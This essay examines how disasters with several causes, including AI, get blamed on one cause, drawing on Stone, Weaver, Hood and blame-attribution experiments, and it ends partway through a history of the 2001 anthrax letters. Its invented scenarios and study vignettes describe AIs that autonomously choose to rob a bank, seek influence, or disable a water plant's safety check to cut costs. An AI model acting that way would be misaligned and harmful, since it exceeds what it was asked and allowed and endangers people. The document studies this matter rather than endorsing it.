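# When a Catastrophe Counts as an AI Disaster: Causal Stories, Blame and Jurisdiction

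## How a disaster with several causes comes to be blamed on one

Most large disasters have several causes, but public argument afterwards usually settles on one or two. Political scientists have studied how this happens since the 1980s, mostly by looking at earthquakes, oil spills, plane crashes and failed government programmes. The research matters for artificial intelligence because many of the catastrophes people fear from it would be *hybrid catastrophes*, in which AI is one cause alongside a pathogen, a perpetrator, a state or an institution's failure. Some people would call such an event an AI disaster, while others would call it terrorism, an act of war or a scandal at a water company, and all of them might have their facts right. The description that prevails affects who pays, who goes to prison, which laws change and which agency receives funding.

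### One poisoning, told four ways

In an invented case, an attacker gets into the control system of a water utility that serves 300,000 people and changes the chemical dosing at the treatment plant. Forty people die and several thousand fall ill before the operators notice. For three weeks beforehand, the attacker had been asking a commercial chatbot about such plants, and it had refused some questions and answered others. The utility had left a remote-access program running behind a password that half the staff knew. State inspectors had not visited in six years because the legislature had cut their budget.

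At the first press conference, the police chief describes the disaster as a mass murder by one person who decided to kill. That account leads to a trial, a long prison sentence and perhaps more detectives to watch for such people.

A week later, the mother of one of the dead tells a reporter that a company sold a product that coached a poisoner. She wants the company to pay and wants a law that keeps such products off the market until someone outside the company has tested them.

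Engineers who have spent their careers on water systems are astonished that anyone is talking about chatbots. They blame the utility for leaving its systems unsecured, and they want security standards, enforced with fines, at every utility in the country, which would be expensive. The inspectors' union blames the legislators who cut the budget and wants the funding restored.

The four accounts are compatible. Nobody would have died without the attacker, and probably nobody would have died if the remote access had been closed. The chatbot's role is harder to judge, because it could have provided uplift without making a counterfactual contribution. *Uplift* is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something, in this case something harmful. *Counterfactual contribution* is how much less likely or less severe the harm would have been without the AI. For example, the chatbot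 might have taught the attacker a great deal about equipment that this particular plant did not have.

Philosophers call the next step *cause selection*, which means picking one or a few of an event's many necessary conditions as "the" cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tend to pick whatever was abnormal in the situation, or a free and deliberate act meant to do harm. People don't blame a fire on oxygen, for example, because oxygen is normally present. By that rule, people would pick the attacker as the cause in the water case. But the rule describes how people talk, and what they consider abnormal changes. Few people would now find a web search a remarkable part of a crime, and a conversation with a chatbot may come to seem just as ordinary. Psychologists have tested such intuitions on cases where a person and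 an AI do harm together. In politics, the people choosing the cause usually have a stake in the choice.

### Where a machine fits in Stone's table

The political scientist Deborah Stone described the politics of choosing which cause to blame in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, a 1989 article now in a Princeton anthology (Stone, 2022). Stone used *causal story* to mean an account of a harm that names its cause and so implies who is responsible and who should fix it. She sorted these stories by whether someone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

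| | Consequences intended | Consequences unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | *Intentional cause*: assault, oppression, conspiracies and programmes that work | *Inadvertent cause*: unforeseen side effects, neglect, carelessness, omission |
| **Unguided action** | *Mechanical cause*: intervening agents, machines, trained animals, brainwashed people | *Accidental cause*: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |

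The attacker is an intentional cause, and lawyers are unlikely to succeed in arguing otherwise. The utility is an inadvertent cause, because its managers ran the plant on purpose and let the password spread but didn't want anyone hurt. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of an open textbook on public administration, also counts well-meant policies that backfire as inadvertent causes. Its examples include the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, an American law that aimed to bring all pupils up to standard in reading and maths but pushed schools into "teaching to the test". The legislature's budget cut could also count as an inadvertent cause.

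A mechanical cause is a thing or person that carries out somebody else's will without exercising any will of its own in the matter. In a later book, Stone defined mechanical causes as things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". *Developing Causal Stories* quotes this definition and adds officials who apply a rule to the letter instead of using their judgment. The chapter's example of a mechanical error is the false missile alert that Hawaii sent to its residents in 2018. The alert went out because of human error, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system. They decided which part of the panic to attribute to a person and which to a machine.

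Machines appear twice in the table. A machine that does what its makers built it to do is a mechanical cause, while one that runs amok counts as an accident, like an earthquake. For a pump or a siren, an investigation can usually settle which it was. A chatbot leaves more room for argument, because nobody writes the particular answer it gives a poisoner. Its developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour with further training. The company in the water case can present the answer as a freak failure of a model it had trained to refuse. Its critics can reply that training had rewarded the model for being helpful, and that it was doing just that. If it then emerges that the company's own tests had caught the model answering one in twenty dangerous questions, and that the company released it anyway, that looks like carelessness, which is an inadvertent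 cause. Stone noticed that accusers can go further and speak of a calculated risk, arguing that a firm that knew the odds and went ahead has more or less chosen the deaths.

So the same chatbot can go into any of the four cells, depending on who is arguing and which documents have become public, while the shared password fits far fewer.

*AI agents*, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction, are even harder to place in the table. Suppose an agent had found the open remote access and changed the dosing itself, in pursuit of a goal its user had set. Stone's mechanical causes have no will of their own, and many people would hesitate to say that about the agent. They might say it changed the dosing deliberately, which describes a purposeful action with no human behind it, and Stone had no reason to include a cell for that in 1989.

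### What a causal story does, and why one wins

In the later book, Stone described quarrels over causal stories as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement's 2015 conference paper, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*). People can use a story that names a cause to defend or attack the existing order. Such a story can oblige someone to stop what they are doing, compensate victims or face punishment. It also gives someone standing to fix the problem and unites people who can now see themselves as victims of the same thing.

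Those last two effects are easy to overlook in the water case. If the poisoning is treated as terrorism, the job of fixing the problem goes to police and intelligence services. If it is treated as an infrastructure failure, the job goes to engineers, and the billions are spent on pipes and control rooms. The job goes to people who test AI models only if the chatbot is blamed, and only that explanation puts the bereaved families in the same camp as everyone else with a grievance against an AI company.

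Stone thought a causal story was more likely to succeed if its proponents were visible, held prominent positions and had access to the media. It also helped if the story fitted widely held values and the national mood, and if its implied remedy did not radically redistribute wealth or power. Stone did not list accuracy. Evidence can still discredit a story, so Stone's claim that in politics "causal theories are neither right nor wrong" is too strong for present purposes. If the attacker's laptop showed that the chatbot conversations took place after the break-in, for example, that would disprove the mother's version. But such evidence tends to arrive long after the press conference, which is held on the first day.

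Stone also considered stories in which the cause is a whole system, such as many interacting parts, long-standing institutional habits or a history. Such a story is often the most accurate one, but it does badly in politics because it gives no single actor control over the outcome. In practice it works much like a story of accident. If everyone contributed a little, nobody in particular has to act, and people who oppose action can keep pointing to the complexity. The full list of causes of a hybrid catastrophe is a story of this kind, so anyone who wants action has to single out one cause from it. This is the main reason to expect that public argument will not stay with the full list for long.

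AI companies would have many of the advantages on Stone's list in such a contest. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a review of research on how issues reach governments, describes work by Khanal and colleagues in which large technology companies act as "super policy entrepreneurs" who steer attention towards some problems and away from others, offer their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. The review also reports a finding by Schiff that gives reason to doubt that public alarm will reliably move policymakers. Public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention when people were discussing the economic side of AI, but not when they were discussing its ethics.

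### Blame avoidance

Anyone who might be blamed for a disaster has a reason to promote a different causal story. Officials and organisations practise *blame avoidance* when they try to keep from being held responsible for a harm. The study of it goes back to Weaver (1986). *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Weaver listed tactics that follow from this. In the poisoning case, *agenda limitation* would mean keeping the inspection cuts out of the hearings. *Passing the buck* might mean asking a commission to report after the election, and *scapegoating* might mean dismissing the utility's head of IT. A senator who votes against AI legislation in the spring and co-sponsors it in the autumn is *jumping on the bandwagon*.

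The British political scientist Christopher Hood divided the participants in these contests into "blame makers" and "blame takers", terms that Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) adopt. They distinguish reactive blame avoidance, which comes after an event, from anticipatory blame avoidance, which comes before it. Much of the anticipatory kind would already be in place by the day of the poisoning. The chatbot's terms of use forbid violent purposes, and a contract makes an outside firm responsible for the utility's network. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Hood called arrangements like the utility's *agency strategies*, because they work by moving formal responsibility rather than by arguing about it.

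It is not obvious whether the incentives, taken together, favour blaming AI. A machine is a convenient scapegoat because it has no voters, it cannot give evidence in its own defence, and officials can blame it without offending colleagues. The utility's managers and the legislators would both gain if public debate in the city focused on chatbots for the next year. But the AI company has lawyers and a strong interest in having the police chief's version accepted. A government that had blocked rules for AI would also have reason to back that version, unlike one that had been asking for such rules.

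Some evidence suggests that dodging blame is a poor strategy, at least for leaders. In the survey experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves 2022), elected executives who claimed blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. This is compatible with Weaver's argument, which concerns what politicians fear. The result applies poorly to companies and utilities, because a public admission can be used against them in a lawsuit.

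### The contest to frame the crisis

In "Crisis exploitation", a 2009 article that drew on fifteen cases, Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell argued that office-holders and their critics compete to impose an interpretation on a major emergency. The parties first disagree about how much the event matters. Some treat it as an unfortunate incident that calls for no great change, others as a threat to arrangements worth defending, and others as an opportunity to get rid of arrangements they never liked. The parties have reason to fight over whether the cause came from outside (an enemy, bad luck) or from inside (negligence, a bad policy) only once the event is seen as a serious crisis.

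Two contests then run side by side, one over whether the governor stays in office and the other over whether policy changes. Their results can be quite different. The governor might resign over the inspection budget while the rules for AI and for water utilities stay unchanged, or might keep the job by leading the campaign for new rules. Boin and colleagues suggested that office-holders tend to fare better when an expert commission runs the inquiry than when a parliamentary one does.

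When an incumbent blames a disaster on AI, the cause at first seems to lie outside the government. It no longer does once someone finds a letter in which the governor's office asked for AI companies to be left alone.

### Venues, jurisdictions and focusing events

Where the argument takes place also shapes it. This point is central to *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. A *venue* is an institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as a committee, an agency or a court. *Jurisdiction* is a venue's recognised right to handle a subject. Their theory, as Signé summarises it, explains why policy can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. A stable group holds a *policy monopoly*, controlling how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it, and change comes when new actors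 gain access to those venues. People who are losing in one venue therefore go "venue shopping" for another that is more likely to accept their definition of the problem.

An unusually wide range of venues could take up a hybrid catastrophe. The water case could go to criminal or civil courts, or to a committee on homeland security, commerce or the environment, and committees do compete for jurisdiction. Each venue will gather different facts. A prosecutor has to prove what the attacker intended and may have little use for the chatbot except as evidence of planning. A civil suit against the AI company can force it to hand over test results that no prosecutor would have asked for. So the label given to the disaster influences which venue takes the case, and that venue then gathers evidence that supports the label. This may make early errors hard to correct.

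A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon, who introduced the idea, wrote that such events "simply bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence on the agenda" (quoted in Warnement). Their force comes from the concentration of harm, so a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 fatal car accidents. Kingdon used the term loosely, applying it also to powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. In 1997, Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition to make it testable. Under his definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and affects a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time.

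The poisoning meets every condition, but the chatbot's part in it may not. Everybody learns of the deaths on the same day, but the conversation logs might not become public until a court filing five months later, long after news coverage has ended. An event can focus attention on water security and have almost no effect on AI policy because one cause was visible on the first day and the other was discovered only through a search warrant.

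### Many disasters change nothing

Labels may be less powerful than all this suggests. Warnement starts by observing that people expect a society to learn from a disaster, but it often does not. After a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, Americans argued about guns, mental illness, school security and violent video games. The following April, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed.

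Birkland's own later work, which Signé reviews, supports the doubt. A focusing event is more likely to open a window for new policy when the public already cares about the subject, organised groups are ready to use the event, and its causes and harms are clear. The causes of a hybrid catastrophe are, by definition, unclear. Even if an issue reaches the agenda, legislators can veto it or parties can trade it away during the bargaining over adoption. Blame can also obstruct adoption. According to Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, politics that relies on negative messages about opponents tends to end in stalemate. Four camps that each blame a different culprit could easily block one another for years.

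The objection has force against the idea that winning the label means winning the law, but less against a slower effect that researchers see when they follow a series of events instead of one. The United States rewrote its aviation security rules very quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet Cobb and Primo pointed out, in a passage that Warnement cites, that none of the issues was new to the political agenda. People had already worked through many of the proposals after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996, so the ideas were ready by 2001. Those earlier events could have this effect because people remembered them as aviation security events. If the water poisoning is remembered as a terrorist attack, it will be a precedent for the next terrorist attack, but probably not for the next time a chatbot helps somebody do harm.

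A sceptic can still argue that the response to a disaster depends more on which proposals are already available than on how the disaster is labelled, and that anyone with a finished proposal and an organisation behind it will find a disaster to attach it to. That may be right. If so, the remedies adopted in real cases would be older than the disaster and fit its causes poorly.

### Five questions for any case

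The research points to five questions about any hybrid catastrophe, real or invented.

1. **Which causes were available?** These are the conditions that people could truthfully have named, including those that hardly anyone did name. In the water case there are at least four.
2. **Who argued for each?** The answer should include what each advocate stood to gain or lose, since a cause with no organised advocate can drop out of the argument however much it contributed.
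3. **When did the evidence arrive?** What matters is the date on which the public could know of a cause, which may be months after investigators knew, and whether a rival story had already settled by then.
4. **Which institution took the matter up?** A court, a committee and a safety regulator ask for different documents. Sometimes no venue takes up a particular cause at all.
5. **Which label lasted?** The first week's headlines are a poor guide. Better signs are the name people use a year or more later, the laws and lawsuits that cite the event, and the list of earlier disasters that reporters attach to the next one.

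## Experiments on whom people blame when a person and an AI cause harm together

When people compete to explain a disaster like the water poisoning, their audience has its own ideas about the cause. People choose causes in fairly regular ways, which psychologists can study by writing a short story about a harm, changing one detail and asking strangers who was at fault.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people attribute causality when a person and an AI commit a crime together. The studies had nearly 700 British and American participants in all, and varied how much of the idea for the crime came from the AI.

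### The bank hack

In every version of the story, someone hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. The suspects are Henry Brown, an ordinary user, and a powerful AI system that millions of people use. Participants rated each suspect from 0 to 100 on four scales: how much the suspect caused the losses, how much blame they deserved, how well they could have foreseen the result, and how likely the losses would have been without them. A low rating on the last scale means the participant thought the losses would probably not have happened without that suspect.

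Fifty people read the first version, in which Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it decides on its own to hack. They rated the AI at 80 and Brown at 42 for causing the losses, and the AI at 78 and Brown at 45 for blame. When Carro and Lagnado asked for reasons, about a quarter of the answers mentioned intention or foresight, a fifth mentioned autonomy, and slightly fewer mentioned that the AI had broken a rule.

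The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much Brown had decided. One group read a version in which he explicitly orders the AI to break into the accounts. They rated Brown as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62, although the AI emptied the accounts. A second group read the original story and again rated the AI as more of a cause, by about 80 to 51. In a third group's version, Brown only tells the AI that he needs money for a political campaign. The AI infers that wealth would increase its own influence and robs the bank to get it.

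That last version resembles the power-seeking that many AI safety researchers fear, yet the ratings were almost the same as when the AI had only taken a vague request too far. With just over fifty people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. But nothing in it suggests that the public would judge a power-seeking AI much more harshly than one that chose a criminal way to carry out a request.

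Later studies reversed the roles and added the company that had developed the AI. The table gives the average rating for causing the losses and then the average for blame.

| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | not in story |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | not in story |
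| AI orders Brown to hack | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | not in story |
| AI asks for money, Brown chooses hacking | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | not in story |
| Brown orders the hack, developer had ignored test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| AI chooses hacking, developer had skimped on tests | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

### When the AI gives the orders

Participants still thought Brown was the main cause when the AI told him to break into the accounts and he did it by hand. He scored above 80 whether he had given the order or obeyed it. The AI was judged less harshly for ordering the crime than Brown was, which suggests that people don't simply blame whoever gave the order.

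When only one party had thought of hacking, participants held that party mainly responsible, but they blamed a human between 20 and 25 points more than an AI for the same conduct. For choosing to rob the bank, they rated Brown's blame at 94 and the AI's at 74. For the fairly innocent act of making a vague request for money, they rated Brown's at 50 and the AI's at 26.

Carro and Lagnado suspect that autonomy explains this. A person can ignore an order from a chatbot, and most readers would expect him to. They may not think the AI is as free to refuse an order from a person, even though commercial chatbots often refuse requests.

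### Adding the developer, and splitting the AI in two

In the fourth study, the AI's developer had also done something wrong. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the company's security tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the company released it anyway to get ahead of its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the company had not tested the system properly, and Brown had left it running while he went grocery shopping.

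Participants treated the company as a major cause in both stories. In one, they rated a man who had set out to rob a bank only eight points higher as a cause than the firm that had sold him the means, a gap that just missed statistical significance. They also thought the firm could have foreseen the losses better than he could. In the other story, they rated the developer highest for both cause and blame. One sentence in the paper's discussion can be read as saying that the AI received the most blame in that story, but in the paper's table the developer's blame score is almost fourteen points higher than the AI's.

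People blamed the company about as much when it had ignored a warning as when it had failed to look for one. The two stories also differ in other ways, which could have affected the result, but it doesn't suggest that a firm can escape blame by not testing.

When a developer was added to the story where the AI chose the crime, Brown's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 38, even though Brown neglected the AI to buy groceries in this version. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. I expect a defence lawyer would find this useful, but the result is fragile because it compares groups that Carro and Lagnado recruited separately, and it only just reached significance.

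When Brown orders the hack, participants rated the likelihood of the losses at 59 without him and only 24 without the AI. So they thought removing the AI would have done far more to prevent the crime than removing Brown, yet they blamed Brown most and the AI least. They may have reasoned that once a company releases a system that can rob banks, somebody will ask it to. Whatever the reason, showing that a disaster would have been much less likely without an AI would not by itself lead people to blame the AI.

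The fifth study divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the crime, and an "agentic tool", which had the access and carried it out. The division made little difference when Brown had ordered the hack. When the AI had chosen it, participants rated the tool at 78 as a cause, the model at 69 and Brown at 25, half his rating when the AI was presented as a single system. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so higher ratings for the AI's parts did not force Brown's down. Describing a machine's workings in detail seems to make the person who used it look less important.

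### Why people pick one cause over another

People generally give more weight to the last link in a chain of events than to the first. But Carro and Lagnado cite work by Reuter and colleagues (2014) in which this preference almost disappeared when the earlier party had broken a norm and the later one had not. In the story where the AI chooses to hack, it is both the last link and the only rule-breaker, so that story cannot separate the effect of being last from the effect of breaking a rule.

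The story in which Brown gives the order is more informative, because both parties break the law and the AI is closer to the loss. Cheung and colleagues (2024) had tested a similar chain with two humans, and their participants mostly picked the person who carried out the deed. When an AI carried it out instead, participants picked the person who gave the order.

Hart and Honoré's rule about free and deliberate acts explains this fairly well. They were comparing human acts with natural events, and later experiments confirmed that people favour the human act as the cause. In this respect, an AI that follows an order is rather like the weather or a loaded gun, but one that comes up with the crime on its own seems to fill the role Hart and Honoré reserved for a person.

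The psychologist Mark Alicke's *culpable control* model (2000) breaks the matter down further. On this account, people judge blame by how much control someone had over a harm, and control has three parts:

- whether the person acted freely and on purpose;
- whether the act physically brought about the harm;
- whether the person wanted and foresaw the result.

When Brown orders the hack, he has the first and third, while the AI mainly has the second. When the AI chooses the hack, it has all three, and Brown has only freedom, since he freely typed a harmless request.

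This fits the results, but Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought anyone had. The wording of the stories also influenced the answers. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", and in the version where Brown orders the crime, Brown is called "a malicious user". In a real case, lawyers would dispute whether such phrases were fair.

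### Machines get more blame in some experiments and less in others

Research on self-driving cars has produced mixed results. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people, and then another 317, stories about crashes in which either a human or a machine had made the mistake. Overall, participants blamed the machine more for the same error. They did not make allowances for situations that are hard for a computer, such as having to cross a line illegally to pass a stopped vehicle, though the researchers had expected them to. Participants also considered the machine more likely to make a mistake, so a belief that it was the better driver does not explain the extra blame. They may hold machines to a higher standard, but the study could not confirm this.

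The result changes when a person shares the driving. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described cars with two drivers, one in charge and the other ready to step in, that hit and killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, human or machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less. For the same failure, the machine's average rating for blame and causal responsibility was 76 in a fully autonomous car, 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it, and 49 when the human was driving and the machine was watching. These figures combine the ratings for the car with those for its manufacturer, so the company benefited too.

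Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry. A rumour soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), 513 American participants read about Jarvis, an employee, a company or a robot that polluted the groundwater by spreading fertiliser on a potato farm. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame far more than which of the three Jarvis was, and participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. But when the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain washed the pollution away, whereas people usually blame humans more for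 worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*.

Their preferred explanation is that once there are victims, people look for a human who can really answer for the harm. That would matter a great deal in a catastrophe, when people would be desperate to find one. But the evidence is thin. The effect was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't, and participants had no other suspect to rate. When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer, blame for the AI hardly changed.

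Together, these findings suggest that people have no general preference for blaming humans or machines, and that blame depends heavily on who else is involved. The bank and car cases fit a rule that people are harsher on machines for mistakes and harsher on humans for deliberate wrongs. The farm case does not fully fit, because the robot got less blame for making people ill even when it had no information that the fertiliser was harmful.

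### Whether people see a mind in the machine

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left nearly all its resident physicians out of the first round of Covid vaccinations. Its leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm, and some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024) opens *It's the AI's fault, not mine* with this incident and asks whether an AI makes a better scapegoat when people think it has a mind.

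In Joo's first study, 180 people divided responsibility for AI misdeeds among four parties. They assigned 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 per cent to the company, 17 per cent to the government and 8 per cent to the AI. Participants who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share. Joo then described some AIs as if they were people. One was described as a tall man of thirty with a dog and a favourite film, and participants found it more at fault than a nameless program.

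It is less clear whether this reduced anyone else's blame. In a third study, giving the AI a personality raised its share of the blame from about 6 to 10 per cent and lowered the company's from 29 to 23, but both changes were significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. In the second study, where participants could rate each party freely, the company's blame did not fall. So an AI may reduce its maker's blame only when a fixed total is divided among the parties, as when a court divides damages between defendants.

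The format also explains part of the gap between Joo's 8 per cent and the AI's blame score of 78 in the first bank study. Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame everyone heavily, and at that stage they had only two parties to judge.

An AI's human-like behaviour may affect blame more than a human-like description of it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit even when its autonomy had not contributed to the result. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans read several pages about AI and rank users, developers and AI systems by responsibility for various harms. Texts about how models "think" and "make decisions" had little or no more effect than texts that avoided such phrases.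 However, these were background articles, whereas Joo described the culprit itself. Hou and colleagues also leave open what years of exposure to such language might do.

### Party labels and job titles

Participants in the experiments so far had no political reason to prefer one culprit, but many people would after a real disaster. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and the following May the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans to rank seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage. *Assigning Blame* (2006), a description of the study by the terrorism research consortium START, puts the sample at 397 adults nationwide.

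Some respondents saw each official's party, some saw the job title and some saw both. Party labels led people to blame officials from the other side. Job titles led to more principled judgments, based on what each official was responsible for. A follow-up experiment in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) found that job titles shifted Republicans' and Democrats' judgments in the same direction, despite their different views about the federal government's role.

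Although an AI system has no political party, the politicians who resisted or demanded rules for it do. If one party is known for siding with the AI industry by the time of a disaster, blaming AI will be a way of blaming that party, and its supporters will have a reason to blame the terrorist or the water company instead. Information about duties might counteract this. Participants learned from the bank stories what a competent developer would have tested, much as people learn from an official's job title what the official is responsible for. The public has no similarly settled idea of what most AI companies are responsible for.

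After real disasters, too, people can concentrate blame on one person. Oz and Bisgin (2016), in *Attribution of Responsibility and Blame Regarding a Man-made Disaster*, collected 664,775 tweets about the contaminated tap water in Flint, Michigan. A task force had found fault with several state, county and federal bodies. In a sample of 892 tweets that volunteers labelled by hand, the governor drew 3.5 times as much blame as anyone else. People who blamed the Republicans were more negative about the governor, a Republican, than people who blamed the Democrats. Partisanship may have shaped the blame, or anger at the governor may have spread to his party.

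### From a hacked bank to a catastrophe

The bank stories involve losses of millions of dollars but no deaths, and none of the experiments here approaches the scale of a poisoned city or a pandemic. Grief and fear could change whom people blame as well as how much. The participants were volunteers on British and American survey sites who answered for a small fee, and they disagreed widely. In the first bank study, ratings of Brown as a cause averaged 42 with a standard deviation of 33 points, so many people thought him largely innocent and many did not.

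The stories also begin by stating what investigators have confirmed, which people judging a real attack would not yet know. The experiments do not show whether people would change their minds when the evidence arrived.

With those reservations, the results suggest that a terrorist who orders an AI to help with an attack will take most of the blame. The prediction is stronger for an attacker who only gets advice from a chatbot and carries out the attack himself, because he also performs the final act that causes the harm. No study tested exactly that case, but in the closest story, where Brown chooses the hack and carries it out, participants rated him 94 for blame and the AI 26. Most people would call such an attack terrorism.

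People could still blame the company behind the chatbot heavily. The developer who scored 78 for blame had known of the danger, so the company would be best protected if the public did not know its test results. Carro and Lagnado did not include a developer that had tested the system carefully and released it in good faith, so how much blame such a company would avoid is unknown.

The result should be the opposite when an AI agent chooses harmful means by itself. If someone asks an agent to cut a water plant's costs and it disables a safety check to do so, people will probably blame the agent and its developer, and put fairly little blame on the person who asked. Hybrid catastrophes of this kind are the most likely to be called "AI disasters".

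That could change if an employee was supposed to be watching the agent. Brown wasn't blamed more for going to the shops, perhaps because nobody expects an ordinary user to supervise a chatbot, but a plant operator on shift is more like the driver of a partly automated car. In the driving experiments, people blamed the machine and its maker less when a human had failed to step in. Psychologists have begun to study officials in a similar position, as Liu and Li (2026) did with AI-assisted legal decisions in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*. An organisation that has a person supervise the machine, but with little time or information to overrule it, may therefore already have someone to blame if something goes wrong.

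## The anthrax letters of 2001: a foreign state, a terrorist group or a government scientist

Participants in the bank-hacking experiments learned at the outset what each suspect had done. The public had to wait almost seven years for the government to name a culprit after someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators in the autumn of 2001. Congress passed its main laws on biological attacks while investigators were still looking, so the case is a useful check on how far policy depends on knowing who was responsible.

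The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the government's final account of the case, dates the first postmarks to 18 September, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Those letters went to news organisations in New York and, apparently, to a tabloid publisher in Florida. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to the Democratic senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Another 17 fell ill, and 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution.

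At first nobody knew there had been an attack. Doctors had blamed the earliest skin infections on spider bites and other minor causes. Investigators had reason to suspect terrorism only when a Florida hospital found inhalation anthrax in two men from the same company. Officials announced the first case on 4 October, and the first letters turned up the following week. They were dated "09-11-01" and contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great".

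### From al-Qaeda to a laboratory in ten weeks

On 12 October, Vice President Dick Cheney said the government should "proceed on the basis that it could be linked" to Osama bin Laden, whose followers had trained to use such weapons. The Independent's *Cheney says anthrax could be linked to bin Laden* also reported that the FBI saw no clear link even between the Florida cases and the one in New York. Eleven days later, *Anthrax Found at Off-Site White House Mail Facility* (Ross, 2001), written for a government news service, reported that officials suspected international terrorism but had no hard evidence.

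Iraq was the next suspect. In late October, ABC News cited anonymous sources who claimed that the powder contained bentonite, an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme. The White House denied it within days, and no test ever found any. Peter Jahrling, an Army scientist, made a related mistake. Because the spores contained a trace of silicon, he said publicly that someone had weaponised them, meaning treated them to spread more easily through the air. Such treatment would have suggested a state programme. Sandia National Laboratories later found that the silicon had accumulated inside the spores' coats as they grew, and Jahrling withdrew the claim in 2008.

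Meanwhile, the FBI thought the source was probably domestic. Its *Amerithrax Press Briefing* (2001), released on 9 November, described a solitary man with access to anthrax and probably some scientific background, who might work in a laboratory. Officials told reporters that he probably had nothing to do with 11 September and that the Islamist phrases in the letters might be a ruse, according to The Washington Post's *FBI anthrax profilers see a loner* (2001). They had not ruled out al-Qaeda. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was more cautious, saying in a television interview that the authorities could not be certain the source was domestic, as The Irish Times' *FBI says anthrax suspect likely domestic* reported.

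The bacteria supported the FBI. They belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. Investigators eventually established that just 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones had held it before the attacks. *FBI fears 'inside job' on anthrax attacks* (Gumbel, 2001) reported that by early December agents were questioning people from the old American weapons programme. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2001), the president's spokesman told reporters on 17 December that the evidence was "increasingly looking like it was a domestic source", but warned that the source of the anthrax and the person who sent it "do not have to be tied". He was right, since a foreign group could have stolen American spores. The distinction also allowed officials to accept the laboratory evidence without giving up the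 terrorist explanation.

In February 2003, 14 months after the White House had pointed to a domestic source for the letters, Secretary of State Colin Powell held up a small vial at the UN Security Council and said that about that much anthrax had shut down the Senate in 2001. He then said that Saddam Hussein had not accounted for "even one teaspoonful" of it. UN News' *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024) recounts the speech, which was part of the American case for invading Iraq the next month. Powell used the letters to illustrate the danger from Iraq, though he did not accuse Iraq of sending them.

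### The wrong scientist, and then another

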